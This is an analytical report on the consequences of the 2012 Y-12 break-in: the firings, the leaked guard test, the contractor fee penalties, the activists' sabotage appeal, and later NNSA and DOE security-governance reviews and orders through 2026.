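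The argument is convincing about what would have happened once the guards recognised an attack. The first officer at the scene behaved casually towards three people who offered him bread, but he is unlikely to have treated men with rifles the same way. Commandos would also have had to break into the HEUMF, probably with explosives, which nobody would have mistaken for maintenance work. The tactical teams and armoured vehicles that arrived too late to stop the activists might then have arrived in time to fight.

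This argument is much less convincing for the approach to the building. The intruders' peacefulness cannot explain why the guards ignored the alarms, because the guards did not yet know who the intruders were. A commando cutting the same fence would have set off the same sensors, and the same officers would have had to assess the alarms. The sharpshooters needed a clear view, which the site had failed to provide. Commandos would also have moved much faster than three people with an average age of 67, leaving the guards less time to correct their mistake. They could have reached the wall with their weapons ready before anyone knew they were there, depriving the site of the warning time that its fences, sensors and cameras were supposed to provide.

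## Who was held responsible

The first sanctions came on 10 August 2012, 13 days after the break-in. The guard company, WSI-Oak Ridge, dismissed Kirk Garland, the first officer to reach the activists. The same day, plant manager Darrel Kohlhorst retired, and NNSA gave the operator, B&W Y-12, 30 days to show why it should keep its contract, Oak Ridge Today reported. By February 2013, DOE had also moved five federal officials out of their posts but had fired none.

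### The officer at the scene

According to Garland, his dismissal letter said he had failed to take immediate control of the intruders. He replied that he was alone with them for only three to five minutes, and that they obeyed his orders while he waited for a supervisor. He also said Y-12 had never trained him to handle demonstrators, though he acknowledged that other sites had.

Garland said his bosses praised him in the first hours after the break-in and that one suggested he might deserve a commendation (Jacobson, 2014, *At Oak Ridge*). If so, the company may have dismissed him partly because of outside criticism. Garland had earned about $85,000 a year at Y-12 and later found work as a prison guard for about $28,000.

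POGO called Garland a scapegoat and wanted WSI to reinstate him. It pointed out that only he had been dismissed, while other employees of the two contractors had moved to new jobs or retired. His union took the case to arbitration, with a six-hour hearing in April 2014. That August, Schneider (2014) reported in *At Oak Ridge* that the arbitrator had ruled for G4S Government Solutions, the former guard company. Garland said he had no further appeals.

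The ruling decided whether the guard got his job and back pay, but POGO's complaint was that his punishment was disproportionate, since other people's mistakes had let the activists reach the building. Guards could learn a useful lesson from his dismissal, which was to secure intruders at once. But firing him could not get a camera repaired, and guards may also have learned that the lowest-ranking person takes the blame.

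### The guard company and the leaked test

After the break-in, NNSA made WSI, which had held a separate contract, a subcontractor to B&W Y-12. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told the House Armed Services subcommittee that this put security in a single line of command. POGO found the arrangement almost laughable because WSI would report to B&W Y-12 rather than the government on its corrections.

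WSI was soon in trouble again. On 27 August 2012, HSS began a comprehensive inspection of Y-12 that included a test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the night before guards were due to take the test, an HSS inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard force official escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the questions and answers had reached the vehicle. HSS had meant them only for "Trusted Agents", people allowed to see test material in advance to check it.

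| Who had the test | What they did with it |
|---|---|
| HSS | Emailed it in encrypted form to B&W Y-12 and NNSA's local office, and asked them to check its accuracy |
| B&W Y-12 | Forwarded it to a WSI manager who was not a Trusted Agent |
| The WSI manager | Forwarded it to two guard force officers, who were not Trusted Agents either |
| One of these officers | Sent back comments, announced the questions at a daily planning meeting and emailed them to the shift captains |
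| At least two captains | Forwarded it to their subordinates |
| A lieutenant | Made copies for the guards and forwarded it to his own subordinates, one of whom passed it to the official with the patrol vehicle |

WSI staff all denied intending to cheat. Supervisors said they thought the document was a training aid and had not noticed the heading that identified it as a test. The Inspector General had no direct evidence of cheating but did not believe that they had missed the heading. In his email to the captains on 23 August, the officer had also warned that it would be unwise for a guard to have the questions "in hand during an audit".

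That warning caused a second scandal. On 31 August, B&W Y-12 sent WSI a cure notice, a formal demand to correct the problems behind the leak. WSI's reply contained two copies of the officer's email, one of them without the words about the audit. B&W Y-12 feared a cover-up and contacted the Inspector General on 19 September. The officer said he had considered altering the email because people might misunderstand it, decided against it, and then printed the wrong version by mistake. The investigators could not determine whether this was true. WSI dismissed him for being less than truthful.

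WSI was only partly at fault for the leak. NNSA's security official at Y-12 had also received the test, but said it was not his role to comment on it. HSS officials told the investigators that federal staff at many sites lacked the detailed knowledge to check such tests, and that the "eyes on, hands off" approach made it necessary to send test material to the contractors. WSI therefore helped to check a test that its own guards were taking.

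NNSA denied that its oversight system had contributed and blamed a contractor official for abusing the Trusted Agent arrangement. The Inspector General accepted that the contractor's controls had failed, but thought the deeper problem was that federal officials knew too little about security and stayed out of it. The Inspector General's explanation better accounts for why the test reached the contractor at all, though NNSA's fits what happened afterwards.

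HSS rewrote the test before using it, and began sending material in emails that recipients could not forward. The leak may not have been the first, because a senior B&W official said he had handled test material in a similar way at another high-security site. B&W Y-12 later asked the DOE Office of Inspector General to clarify that the official had shown proposed tests to guard force managers there to check, and had not routinely given them to the guards.

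B&W Y-12 announced in late September that it would end WSI's contract, and then took over the guarding itself. Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee, said the contract had been about to expire anyway. The change fixed one defect by making the same company responsible for both the guards and the cameras they needed. But that company was also the one that had first passed the test along.

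Most of the guards probably stayed. New guards needed security clearances, so Y-12 could not have replaced a whole force quickly. The total number of guards is classified, and there is no public count of how many stayed.

### What the operator lost in fees

In a "show cause" letter to B&W Y-12 dated 10 August, NNSA listed security clauses in the contract, demanded corrective action and gave the company 30 days to explain why NNSA should not terminate the contract for default. According to POGO, the contract had been worth $9.5 billion over the years.

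NNSA did not terminate the contract, so the main financial penalty was a smaller award fee. Under this kind of contract, the government pays the cost of running the site plus a fee, which is the company's profit. NNSA divides the available fee among different parts of the work, such as weapons production, fuel for naval reactors and security. At the end of the year, it rates the company's performance and decides how much of the fee for each part to pay.

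Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee gave the figures for 2011 and 2012 at the February 2013 hearing. *NNSA Releases Detailed FY 2013 Fee Info for Weapons Complex Sites* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reported those for 2013.

| Fiscal year | Fee available ($ million) | Fee earned ($ million) | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| 2012 | about 60 (calculated) | 36 | 60% |
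| 2013 | 76.6 | 43.9 | 57% |

The full payment for 2011 came with an excellent rating for security. Poneman said that for 2012, NNSA withheld the entire fee available for security and then cut the company's fee further. Cooper attributed $12 million to the security failure, about half of the roughly $24 million the company failed to earn. The rest was presumably lost on other parts of the work.

There was no further break-in in 2013, but B&W Y-12 earned a smaller share of its available fee than in 2012, though about $8 million more in cash. Its share was the lowest in the weapons complex, while its sister company at Pantex earned 88 percent. NNSA marked B&W Y-12 down partly for continuing security problems, including a machine gun that went off accidentally inside an armoured vehicle in July 2013. It also cited trouble with the design and cost of the Uranium Processing Facility, a major construction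 project at the site.

A fee divided this way gives a company only a weak reason to repair cameras. In an invented example, $12 million of a $60 million fee depends on security, and neglecting repairs creates a 5 percent chance each year of a failure that costs the company the whole $12 million. The expected loss is $600,000. If the company can earn $2 million by moving its technicians to a new alarm system and finishing it on time, it can expect to make more money by neglecting repairs.

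DOE's Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, suggested making security part of the performance measures for every mission, so that a company could not earn its full fee for any mission without protecting the site. If a failure put the entire $60 million at risk, the expected loss in the example would be $3 million, and the company would put the repairs first. This works only if NNSA finds out about neglect. In 2011, NNSA paid the full fee because the contractor's own reports looked good.

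Cooper also asked whether the government could recover some of the $150 million it had spent on Y-12's security, or fine the company. Poneman replied that DOE would enforce its rights under the contract and might refuse to pay some costs, but he gave no amount. DOE could already impose civil penalties, and it was reviewing whether that power needed to be expanded to cover the security of nuclear material.

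### A new operator, but no termination

B&W Y-12 ran the site for another 23 months after the break-in. By February 2013, NNSA had selected a new contractor, and on 1 July 2014 Consolidated Nuclear Security took over Y-12 and Pantex under a combined contract. Poneman listed the new contractor among the steps taken since the break-in and said it offered a chance to improve the security culture. B&W Y-12 kept its existing contract but lost the competition for the next one, so the change was less clearly a sanction than Poneman's account makes it sound. How much the break-in counted against the company in that competition is not public.

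The long handover shows why the threat in the show cause letter was hard to carry out. At least 16 months passed between NNSA's choice of a successor and the day it took over. During that time, the site still had to make weapon parts and guard the uranium, and B&W Y-12 was the company that knew how. NNSA had halted nuclear operations for about two weeks after the break-in and caught up with about $34,000 of overtime, but it could not close the site for a year while it looked for a replacement.

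NNSA also has few replacements to choose from, because few companies have run a nuclear weapons plant. B&W companies had run both Y-12 and Pantex, and Consolidated Nuclear Security then took over both. If it failed at one, NNSA could no longer turn to a separate company running the other.

A new operator also takes over most of the old workforce. Before the handover, Jacobson reported, B&W Y-12 approved 106 employees for voluntary departure, and another 56 retired outside that programme. The programme was meant to save money and remove duplication between the two plants, not to punish anyone, and fewer people applied than the new company had wanted. B&W Y-12's top two officials had already left after the break-in, but no public breakdown shows how many security managers stayed. The new contract could bring different leaders and incentives, but many of the employees who had grown used to broken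 cameras probably remained.

### The federal officials

Poneman told the subcommittee that DOE had removed the three top headquarters officials responsible for nuclear security and the two top relevant federal officials at the site. Most had left NNSA. He gave no names or dates. NNSA's Administrator, Thomas D'Agostino, was still in office when he appeared at a House hearing in September 2012. By February 2013, Neile Miller was acting in his place, but the hearing records do not connect D'Agostino's departure with the break-in.

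Rogers complained that NNSA had reassigned officials or let them retire, while the only people to lose their jobs were "a few guards". "This is not accountability," he said. Cooper asked Poneman what punishment he himself had received. Poneman accepted responsibility but answered only that he was working on the problem as hard as he could.

Representative Michael Turner of Ohio tried to find out whether a federal employee could ever be fired for a security failure. Poneman eventually said yes, but that federal employees were entitled to due process. DOE had therefore removed the officials from security work first and was pursuing further discipline separately. Rogers thought DOE could have fired them and let them appeal.

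Rogers cited as his model Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary who dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general after nuclear security failures in 2007 and 2008. General Donald Alston, who had worked on the Air Force's response, said the service had spent nine months on the problem without satisfying anyone, and that the dismissals focused its attention as nothing else had. But he doubted that firing people alone would have produced all the changes DOE needed.

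Removing officials was still useful, because it let NNSA bring in people who knew more about security. The agency hired four senior staff, including a new security chief with more than 30 years' experience of nuclear security at the Pentagon. Firing the old officials would have sent a stronger signal but been harder to justify. Sanctions on individuals work best when officials know beforehand what they will answer for, but some of these officials had worked under a policy that seemed to forbid them to intervene, and nobody at the hearing could say exactly who had been responsible for what.

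### The activists

At the September 2012 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Representative Joe Barton of Texas asked Megan Rice to stand up in the audience and thanked her for exposing the weaknesses at Y-12. Prosecutors first charged the three activists with trespassing, a misdemeanour, and with damaging government property. When the three refused to plead guilty, the prosecutors dropped the trespassing charge and added sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

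A jury convicted all three on both counts on 8 May 2013, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Three years after break-in, protesters return to Y-12* (2015). Judge Amul Thapar sentenced Rice to 35 months, and Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, who had longer criminal records, to 62 months each.

On 8 May 2015, the Sixth Circuit overturned the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The law requires an intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct "the national defense", which the majority took to mean the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself against attack. The government therefore had to prove that the activists wanted to reduce that capacity or knew that their actions were practically certain to do so.

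The prosecutors argued that the activists must have known they would disrupt the plant. The judges replied that Y-12 held no complete weapons and that the government had not shown that the shutdown affected the nuclear arsenal. They added that the activists had not diverted the guards from their duties, since responding to intruders was the guards' job. As an illustration, the court said that slashing an F-15 fighter's tyres would be sabotage at a forward base in Alaska but not in a museum.

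The prosecutors also relied on the activists' own statements. Rice, for example, had said she wanted to begin the work of disarmament. The court considered this a motive rather than an intent. The activists hoped their protest would eventually lead to disarmament, but their immediate purpose in painting slogans and hanging banners was to protest. In an earlier case, by contrast, protesters had attacked the lid of a missile silo with a jackhammer, and one testified that they were trying to disable the weapon.

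*USA v. Michael Walli* (2015) upheld the convictions for damaging property but cancelled all the sentences. The three left prison on 16 May 2015, after about two years. On 15 September, Thapar resentenced them to time served (Loller, *Nun who vandalized uranium bunker resentenced to time served*, 2015). They also received two years' probation, during which they could not enter any US nuclear facility, and still owed $52,000 in restitution (The Nuclear Resister, *Transform Now Plowshares trio receive “unsupervised” supervised probation at resentencing*, 2015).

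Prison kept the three protesters away from Y-12 for two years, but there is little sign that it deters people like them. Oak Ridge Today reported that Walli had finished an eight-month federal sentence about six months before the break-in. Boertje-Obed had more than 20 convictions. In August 2015, while awaiting new sentences, all three returned to Oak Ridge and joined about 125 other activists in a rally and march.

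## Reviews of how NNSA governs security, 2012 to 2014

Four reviews between August 2012 and the end of 2014 examined why NNSA had let Y-12's security decline. They broadly agreed that responsibility for security was confused, but disagreed about how closely federal staff should supervise contractors.

| Review | Who ordered it | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Security Task Force, led by Brigadier General Sandra Finan | NNSA's Administrator, in August 2012 | Studied how NNSA organised its federal security staff and how they assessed contractors. It reported in November 2012. |
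| Three outside advisers | Energy Secretary Steven Chu | Made a short study of security at sites with Category I material and read earlier reviews. Each adviser wrote Chu a letter. |
| GAO audit | Members of the House of Representatives | Interviewed federal and contractor staff from all seven NNSA sites and visited three. It reported in May 2014. |
| Congressional advisory panel | Congress | Examined how NNSA was governed as a whole. It gave an interim report in March 2014 and a final one later that year. |

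The three advisers were Donald Alston, the retired Air Force general; Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin; and Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC. Finan was less of an outsider, but her findings were still harsh. She held a senior post at NNSA during her review and also served for a time as acting head of DNS, the agency's headquarters security office.

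### Nobody clearly in charge

Before the break-in, Y-12 could receive security instructions from two parts of NNSA headquarters. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told the House Armed Services subcommittee in February 2013 that DNS had exercised some direct authority over the sites, although another office was supposed to manage them. Finan's task force found that DNS issued guidance both formally and informally. Much of it was vague, and site offices differed in what they accepted. Some senior DNS managers also wanted as much distance as possible from HSS, which wrote DOE's security policy.

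The advisers had similar trouble. Meserve wrote to Chu that they had struggled to get a clear organisation chart for security oversight in DOE. Alston could not find out who at headquarters was accountable for following up security deficiencies or testing new security systems. Finan's mandate covered only NNSA, but she saw signs of the same confusion in the rest of DOE, and Meserve recommended a broader review of how the department managed security.

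Under Finan's proposal, one headquarters office would direct security at all the sites, while DNS would set requirements and test whether the sites met them. NNSA would also drop its own looser rules and treat DOE's directives as the minimum.

Alston wanted common standards across DOE. He argued that Category I material should require the same measures at Savannah River as at Y-12. His position is hard to reconcile with the 2008 threat policy, which DOE had tailored to individual sites. Uniform rules make sites easier to compare, but they don't account for differences in terrain. DOE could perhaps have satisfied both aims by requiring the same level of performance everywhere and letting the equipment vary.

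### Reading reports instead of testing guards

Finan told the subcommittee that an evaluator should devise an attack scenario and then watch the guards respond. Under the "eyes on, hands off" approach, NNSA had let contractors choose the scenarios. Federal staff mostly read what the contractors wrote, but the volume and variety of formats made trends hard to identify. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in March 2013, Representative Tim Murphy quoted the task force's conclusion that the federal organisation was "incapable of performing effective security performance assessment".

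According to Finan's testimony, which GAO later reported, one reason was that NNSA's leaders had allowed a culture that emphasised cost containment "to the detriment" of the security programme. NNSA also lacked people with the right experience. A 2004 review led by the retired admiral Hank Chiles had called for better training and careers for federal security staff. According to Finan, NNSA responded with minimal training and a programme for young leaders, then assumed it had solved the problem. The programme brought in people with little or no security expertise, some of whom had little interest in it, and security staff still had no career path.

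Finan proposed three levels of assessment. The contractor would still inspect itself, but would have to run real tests and record every fault, including those it fixed on the spot, to reveal recurring problems. A federal team reporting to the DNS chief would then test each site. Finan did not want site office staff to lead this work because she doubted their independence from the contractor. Finally, HSS would inspect the sites and check how well the contractor and the federal team had assessed them.

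If the federal team found a problem that the contractor had failed to identify, the failure would automatically count as a significant finding. Without such a rule, a contractor may gain by keeping quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting and repairing a fault costs a contractor $50,000. If the contractor says nothing, a federal test has a 20 percent chance of exposing the fault, in which case the contractor pays for the repair plus a penalty. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty is more than $200,000. If the tests expose half of all unreported faults, any penalty above $50,000 is enough. But if federal staff only read the contractor's records, the chance of exposure is close to zero, and no realistic penalty would make reporting cheaper.

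### The same findings as in 2005

Finan's task force noted that its findings closely resembled those of earlier reviews, particularly the Chiles review and the one led by Admiral Richard Mies. The *Mies Executive Summary and Report* (2005) had found that headquarters "inappropriately delegated virtually all security oversight" to the sites, and had criticised fragmented responsibility and a shortage of trained security staff.

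DOE showed the outside advisers a chart that graded its progress on about 111 of Mies's recommendations. Alston compared the grades only quickly with what he was seeing in 2012, but he disagreed with a number of them. He told the House Armed Services subcommittee that he saw no evidence of anyone going back to the report.

Two of the officials responsible for NNSA confirmed this at the same hearing. Poneman said he had learned of the Mies review only after the break-in and did not know who would have told him about a report from 2005. Neile Miller, NNSA's acting administrator, had joined the agency in 2010 and taken about a year to become familiar with the review. She had begun work on cultural problems inside NNSA but had not raised the review with Poneman.

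Some people at DOE blamed the lack of progress on frequent changes of leadership. Alston saw a more fundamental problem, writing that safety, security, science and production competed for the same money and attention, so security had consistent support only in a crisis. At the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, Representative Diana DeGette of Colorado described the resulting cycle, in which NNSA responded aggressively after each incident, then relaxed the rules as time passed and the laboratories complained about paperwork, and another incident followed.

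Finan proposed a security "road map" that would combine the recommendations of her task force and earlier reviews, state what NNSA wanted its security programme to become, and lay out the steps. The Administrator would sign it, and named people would be responsible for each action and report on their progress. The task force wanted NNSA to give the road map priority over other changes. Mies had already asked for a strategic plan to serve as a "unifying security roadmap" seven years earlier.

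### Two reorganisations and no road map

NNSA began making changes without the road map. This chronology comes mainly from GAO's May 2014 report.

| Date | What NNSA did |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | The acting DNS chief told sites to study the cost and other effects of returning to DOE's security directives. A later memorandum told them to plan the change. |
| 2013 | DNS began regular security inspections of its own at the sites. |
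| May 2013 | An acting administrator approved a new structure, which split security between DNS and a second headquarters office. It took effect in July. |
| September 2013 | The next acting administrator announced another reorganisation, and DNS began to wind down its inspections. |
| February 2014 | The new structure took effect. One office, DNS, again ran the security programme, much as it had before the break-in. |
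| March 2014 | Sites were still at different stages of putting DOE's directives back into their contracts. |

Restoring the directives took a long time partly because they bind a contractor only through its contract. DOE had also replaced its old manuals with shorter orders in June 2011, during its own reform, so the sites were not returning to the same rules they had followed before NNSA issued its Policy Letters in 2010.

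Both reorganisations had a reasonable purpose. The first followed Finan's advice to separate the people who ran security from those who judged it. Miller told Congress she was confident this change would resolve the long-standing problems. Her agency sent its new acting security chief to every site within his first 50 days, with little or no notice, to begin a permanent programme of assessments.

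Her successor as acting administrator thought fewer headquarters offices would clarify the lines of authority. He also wanted to restore the role that the law creating NNSA gave the DNS chief, and he did not consider inspections a primary task for DNS. Ending the inspections removed the federal team from Finan's three levels, though HSS still inspected the sites and site offices still watched the contractors. According to HSS officials, the hands-off practices Finan had criticised generally continued, with some adjustments.

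At the February 2013 hearing, Poneman said that NNSA was still implementing Finan's recommendations. In written answers afterwards, he told the subcommittee that NNSA had implemented all of them. But GAO found no clear evidence of a road map guiding NNSA's actions, and officials at NNSA and HSS told GAO that nobody had drawn one up before the first reorganisation. Some NNSA officials called the period after the break-in "chaotic" or "dysfunctional". A series of acting officials held the top posts, and staff at several sites heard from headquarters much less often.

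GAO concluded that NNSA risked another short-lived response to its security problems and recommended that it produce a road map. GAO compared the road map with practices that had helped other organisations carry out reforms, including setting clear goals, assigning responsibilities and deadlines, measuring results, and changing course when the results are poor. NNSA agreed with the recommendation and expected to finish the road map by 31 December 2014.

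NNSA could fairly reply that some changes, such as surprise visits to the sites, should not wait for a strategy because they were useful whatever structure the agency chose. But moving responsibilities between offices disrupted the staff and brought no benefit unless the new arrangement lasted. A signed road map might not have stopped a new acting administrator from changing his predecessor's plans, but he would at least have had to explain which agreed goal the old structure had failed to meet.

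### Was NNSA itself the problem?

The congressional panel asked whether a semi-autonomous agency could work at all. Its co-chairs, Augustine and Mies, had both reviewed the subject before. In *Governance Panel to Congress*, Schneider and Jacobson (2014) reported the co-chairs' interim testimony that March. Augustine suggested that the NNSA "experiment" had failed, and Mies called the governance model "fundamentally flawed". The panel's final report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, appeared later in 2014.

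The panel recommended putting NNSA fully back into DOE. In 2005, Mies's review had advised giving the NNSA Administrator more autonomy and authority. Both proposals addressed the same weakness. NNSA was separate enough to write its own rules but still answered to a department with its own security staff. Congress could in principle remove this overlap with either change.

Glenn Podonsky, the head of HSS, had reportedly favoured the second option in February 2013, telling a journalist that the weapons complex had worked better before NNSA existed. Poneman said the article had reported Podonsky's comments inaccurately and that DOE supported the existing structure. Representative Mike Rogers raised the stronger objection that in 1999, when DOE ran the weapons sites directly, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could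 not reform itself.

The record since 2009 also only partly supports the panel's diagnosis. If NNSA had not been semi-autonomous, it would not have issued separate Policy Letters, and there would probably have been less dispute over whose rules applied. But DOE itself had started a parallel reform, and HSS, which was outside NNSA, cut back its comprehensive inspections between 2010 and 2012. A merger would have removed one source of confusion, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone tested the alarms.

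Congress did not act quickly on the idea. Tabirian reported in *Lawmakers Revisit Advisory Panel Recommendation to Integrate NNSA Into DOE* that members were still discussing it with the panel's chairmen at a later hearing. The National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, later urged NNSA's leaders to produce a clear strategy and plan for the agency's long-term governance problems. The Academies did not examine whether NNSA also needed a new structure.

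### Too much oversight or too little?

Gregory Friedman, DOE's Inspector General, told the House Armed Services subcommittee that NNSA's contractors had "too little independent oversight". Reviews of NNSA's work as a whole often suggested that there was too much oversight. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) noted that many earlier studies had found burdensome practices that made the sites less efficient. Besides DOE and NNSA, the sites answered to auditors, safety boards, the Pentagon, and state and local regulators. The National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report* called this "excessive and uncoordinated oversight".

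These complaints are compatible, because a site can have many overseers and still get few independent tests. Finan told the subcommittee that contractors did not have the right kind of oversight, and that much of the burden came from compliance paperwork. Augustine had written to Chu that "what is needed is not more inspections but better inspections". He thought tests of security systems too often checked whether the equipment met its design criteria rather than whether it worked in practice. Alston agreed.

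In an example with invented numbers, a contractor's records leave out a broken camera. Reviewing those records twenty times would not reveal the fault. Two independent tests at the fence, each with a 60 percent chance of finding it, would together have an 84 percent chance. NNSA could therefore ask for fewer reports and still learn more, as long as it spent some of the time saved on tests.

The reviewers still disagreed about how closely federal staff should direct the work. Finan thought federal staff had a duty to tell contractors exactly how to protect nuclear material, with detailed standards for tasks such as testing and repairing alarms. Rogers pointed out that Augustine and two outside members of another NNSA review team had cautioned against more hands-on oversight. Finan's approach would have given officials at Y-12 a clear rule to enforce when the camera broke. But detailed standards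 can turn into checklists, and inspectors may then go back to checking compliance instead of performance.

Alston told the subcommittee that central management had benefits for security that it might not have for science. That distinction could limit the disagreement, because NNSA could give a laboratory wide freedom in its research and much less in how it guards plutonium. The National Academies' complaint about overlapping inspections would still apply to security, so any new tests would need to replace older checks.

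By the spring of 2014, NNSA had removed data on various performance measures from the sites' quarterly security reports while it reconsidered what to measure. This was a small loss, since many of the old figures had only counted activity. But NNSA had also ended DNS's new inspections, so HSS was once again the main source of independent tests.

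## The return to a design basis threat and oversight since 2014

DOE broke up HSS in 2014. A new Office of Enterprise Assessments took over the inspections, and the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security (EHSS) took over security policy, so the inspectors no longer worked for the office that wrote the rules. EHSS also became responsible for replacing the 2008 threat policy, which took another two years.

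### An old name for a secret order

On 23 November 2016, DOE approved Order 470.3C, which cancelled the GSP policy and brought back the name "design basis threat". The public catalogue entry for *DOE O 470.3C, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016) does not describe the attackers that sites must defend against or give a deadline for compliance. DOE has amended the order twice. Mark Hojnacke, DOE's director of security policy, outlined the amendments to a contractors' association in two briefings, both titled *Office of Security Policy Update* (2021 and 2023).

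| Edition | Date | Publicly described changes |
|---|---|---|
| 470.3C | 23 November 2016 | Replaced the GSP policy |
| Change 1 | 9 September 2020 | Newer intelligence, an attack scenario with drones, clearer rules on programmes against insiders, and department-wide thresholds for radiological harm and chemical releases |
| Change 2 | 23 February 2024 | Planned topics included a scenario with drones alone, vehicle bombs, site boundaries, and who may accept risk |

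The last row comes from a list that Hojnacke presented nine months before DOE issued Change 2, so the final text may differ. Change 2 is probably still in force. The catalogue entry for the Department of Energy's *DOE O 470.3C Chg 2 (LtdChg), Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024) listed it as current, and a DOE security order of August 2026 still refers to Order 470.3 as the DBT.

Both briefings mention a "Graded" or "Graduated Threat Axis" without explaining it. The name suggests that DOE still assumes stronger attackers for some targets than for others, as it did in 2003 over its inspectors' objections. Neither briefing mentions protesters. The draft policy that HSS abandoned after the break-in had covered more kinds of non-terrorist threat, but the public record doesn't show whether the 2016 order does too.

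Whether a site prepares for drones can depend on whether the DBT includes them. An Inspector General's report quoted by Oak Ridge Today found that contractors' security managers would generally train and test against drones only if DOE identified them as a means of attack. DOE replied that it was already preparing Change 1. A well-run site can therefore be unprepared for a new kind of attack if its contractor waits for DOE to require a defence.

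In August 2021, DOE also issued a new physical protection order whose requirements matched the protection levels in the DBT. According to Hojnacke, the order added requirements for testing security systems and defined operability tests separately from performance tests. Before the break-in, Y-12 had tested some equipment only for basic operation.

Sites could take a long time to adopt the order. Berkeley Lab, a research laboratory that does not make weapons, had until 30 September 2032, according to its contract with the University of California. The weapons sites may have had less time.

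### A new alarm system on old sensors

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) examined Argus, the alarm system whose installation had taken technicians away from repairs before the break-in. Y-12 had finished the project in 2013 for more than $50 million, on schedule and within budget, and had met every baseline requirement. Yet the auditors reported that the system performed so poorly that its managers and a team of consultants thought it needed extensive re-engineering.

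The main problem was that Y-12 had connected Argus to its old sensors and wiring cabinets. Argus was more sensitive than the previous system, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent when the site introduced it. Between May 2012 and July 2014, these alarms made up more than 35 percent of those that operators handled in an average month, although the site had taken steps to reduce them after the break-in. The changeover began around the end of 2011, so Argus may have added to the false alarms that the guards had learned to ignore by July 2012.

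The maps on the operators' screens at Y-12 were also cluttered with features such as parking lots, and their labels differed from those in the old system. Staff raised concerns as early as June 2011, and by October they had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical. The project manager put off dealing with them until the system was running, and security officials were asked not to bring them up at daily project meetings. When the auditors did their review, nearly half of the significant problems remained.

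Argus was also meant to combine alarms with access control. But Y-12 used the new identity-card technology at only about 1 percent of its buildings, and kept its own system for areas that Argus did not control. The two systems could not be connected, which gave the operators more work.

NNSA attributed many of these decisions to limited funds. It had made $80 million available, but the site estimated in a review that a complete system would cost about $300 million. NNSA said the true cost was unknown. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* replied that the agency had spent less than 65 percent of the $80 million and lacked discipline more than money. POGO's argument goes too far, because the unspent money was only about a tenth of the $300 million. Still, that money might have paid for some new sensors, and a lack of funds does not explain why managers kept the operators' complaints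 out of meetings.

NNSA accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it was now tracking alarm repair times and compensatory measures.

### When to trust a contractor's own data

NNSA had never settled how far its staff should rely on contractor assurance systems. Its 2011 policy said this depended on the risk of the work, the contractor's record and the "maturity" of the contractor's system, which determined whether federal staff could rely on its data. In May 2015, GAO reported that headquarters had given the field offices only a general framework for judging maturity. Five of the seven offices had complete procedures, and the other two had none. The five used different rating scales, so a system that passed at one site could have failed at another.

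NNSA had designed a process for checking the field offices' methods, but dropped it as ineffective and didn't replace it. It also had no guidance on how to use the contractors' data when setting the contractors' fees. The field offices were also worried about staffing, and in 2013 they asked headquarters to review how many people they needed. Headquarters began a review but never finished it, and by 2015 the review's data were too old to use. NNSA agreed to write guidance, restore some form of check and study its staffing needs.

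The first full-year evaluation of Y-12's new operator, Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), was a more encouraging sign for federal oversight, though not for the operator. CNS rated its own performance in fiscal year 2015 as very good, but NNSA gave it 57 points out of 100, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *CNS Takes Hit in NNSA Performance Evaluation* (2016). NNSA praised the self-assessment as thorough but said it "did not embrace the expectation of being self-critical". In 2011, by contrast, NNSA had given the previous operator an excellent security rating and its full fee.

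The evaluation criticised CNS for not consistently following security requirements and for repeated failures to protect personal data and sensitive nuclear information. It also found that CNS had no sound strategy for coordinating security among its member companies. Y-12 had also accidentally shipped too much highly enriched uranium to a commercial facility in New York, which raised doubts about its control of nuclear material. CNS said that combining the management of Y-12 and Pantex had brought unexpected challenges, and it reorganised its management.

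CNS received $11.4 million of the nearly $20 million that depended on its performance, the lowest share among NNSA's seven contractors. But it also had nearly $30 million in fixed fees and collected more than $42 million in all, well over four-fifths of the possible total. NNSA planned to tie more of the fixed fees to performance in later years.

### The security order of August 2026

DOE began revising its main security order again in June 2022 and split it into two orders. One of them, 470.1A, is dated 18 December 2024. The Los Alamos contract did not include it until January 2026, according to a contract modification from the Department of Energy (2026). DOE cancelled the order less than seven months later.

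The replacement is Order 470.7, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which the Deputy Secretary approved on 5 August 2026. It cancels eight security orders, including the 2021 orders on physical protection and guards. With it, DOE wants to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with "risk-based security operations", in which each site adapts security to its own risks.

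Each site must have a security plan, and a designated federal official must approve it. The table compares the new order with earlier rules, including those in the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Planning* and *Safeguards and Security Program Operations Management*.

| Subject | Earlier rules | Order 470.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers assumed at NNSA sites | Set by the DBT | The DBT is the "baseline planning document" |
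| Attackers assumed elsewhere in DOE | Set by the DBT | Each part of DOE sets their numbers, equipment and tactics, using threat results that the designated official has approved |
| Accepting risk | Officials specified in the DBT order | The designated federal official |
| Departing from a requirement | The site first had to consult DOE's lawyers and the security office in EHSS | Local federal managers can approve an equivalent measure after consulting the programme office responsible for the site |
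| Testing alarms and cameras | The 2021 order included specific testing requirements | The site's approved plan sets the requirements |

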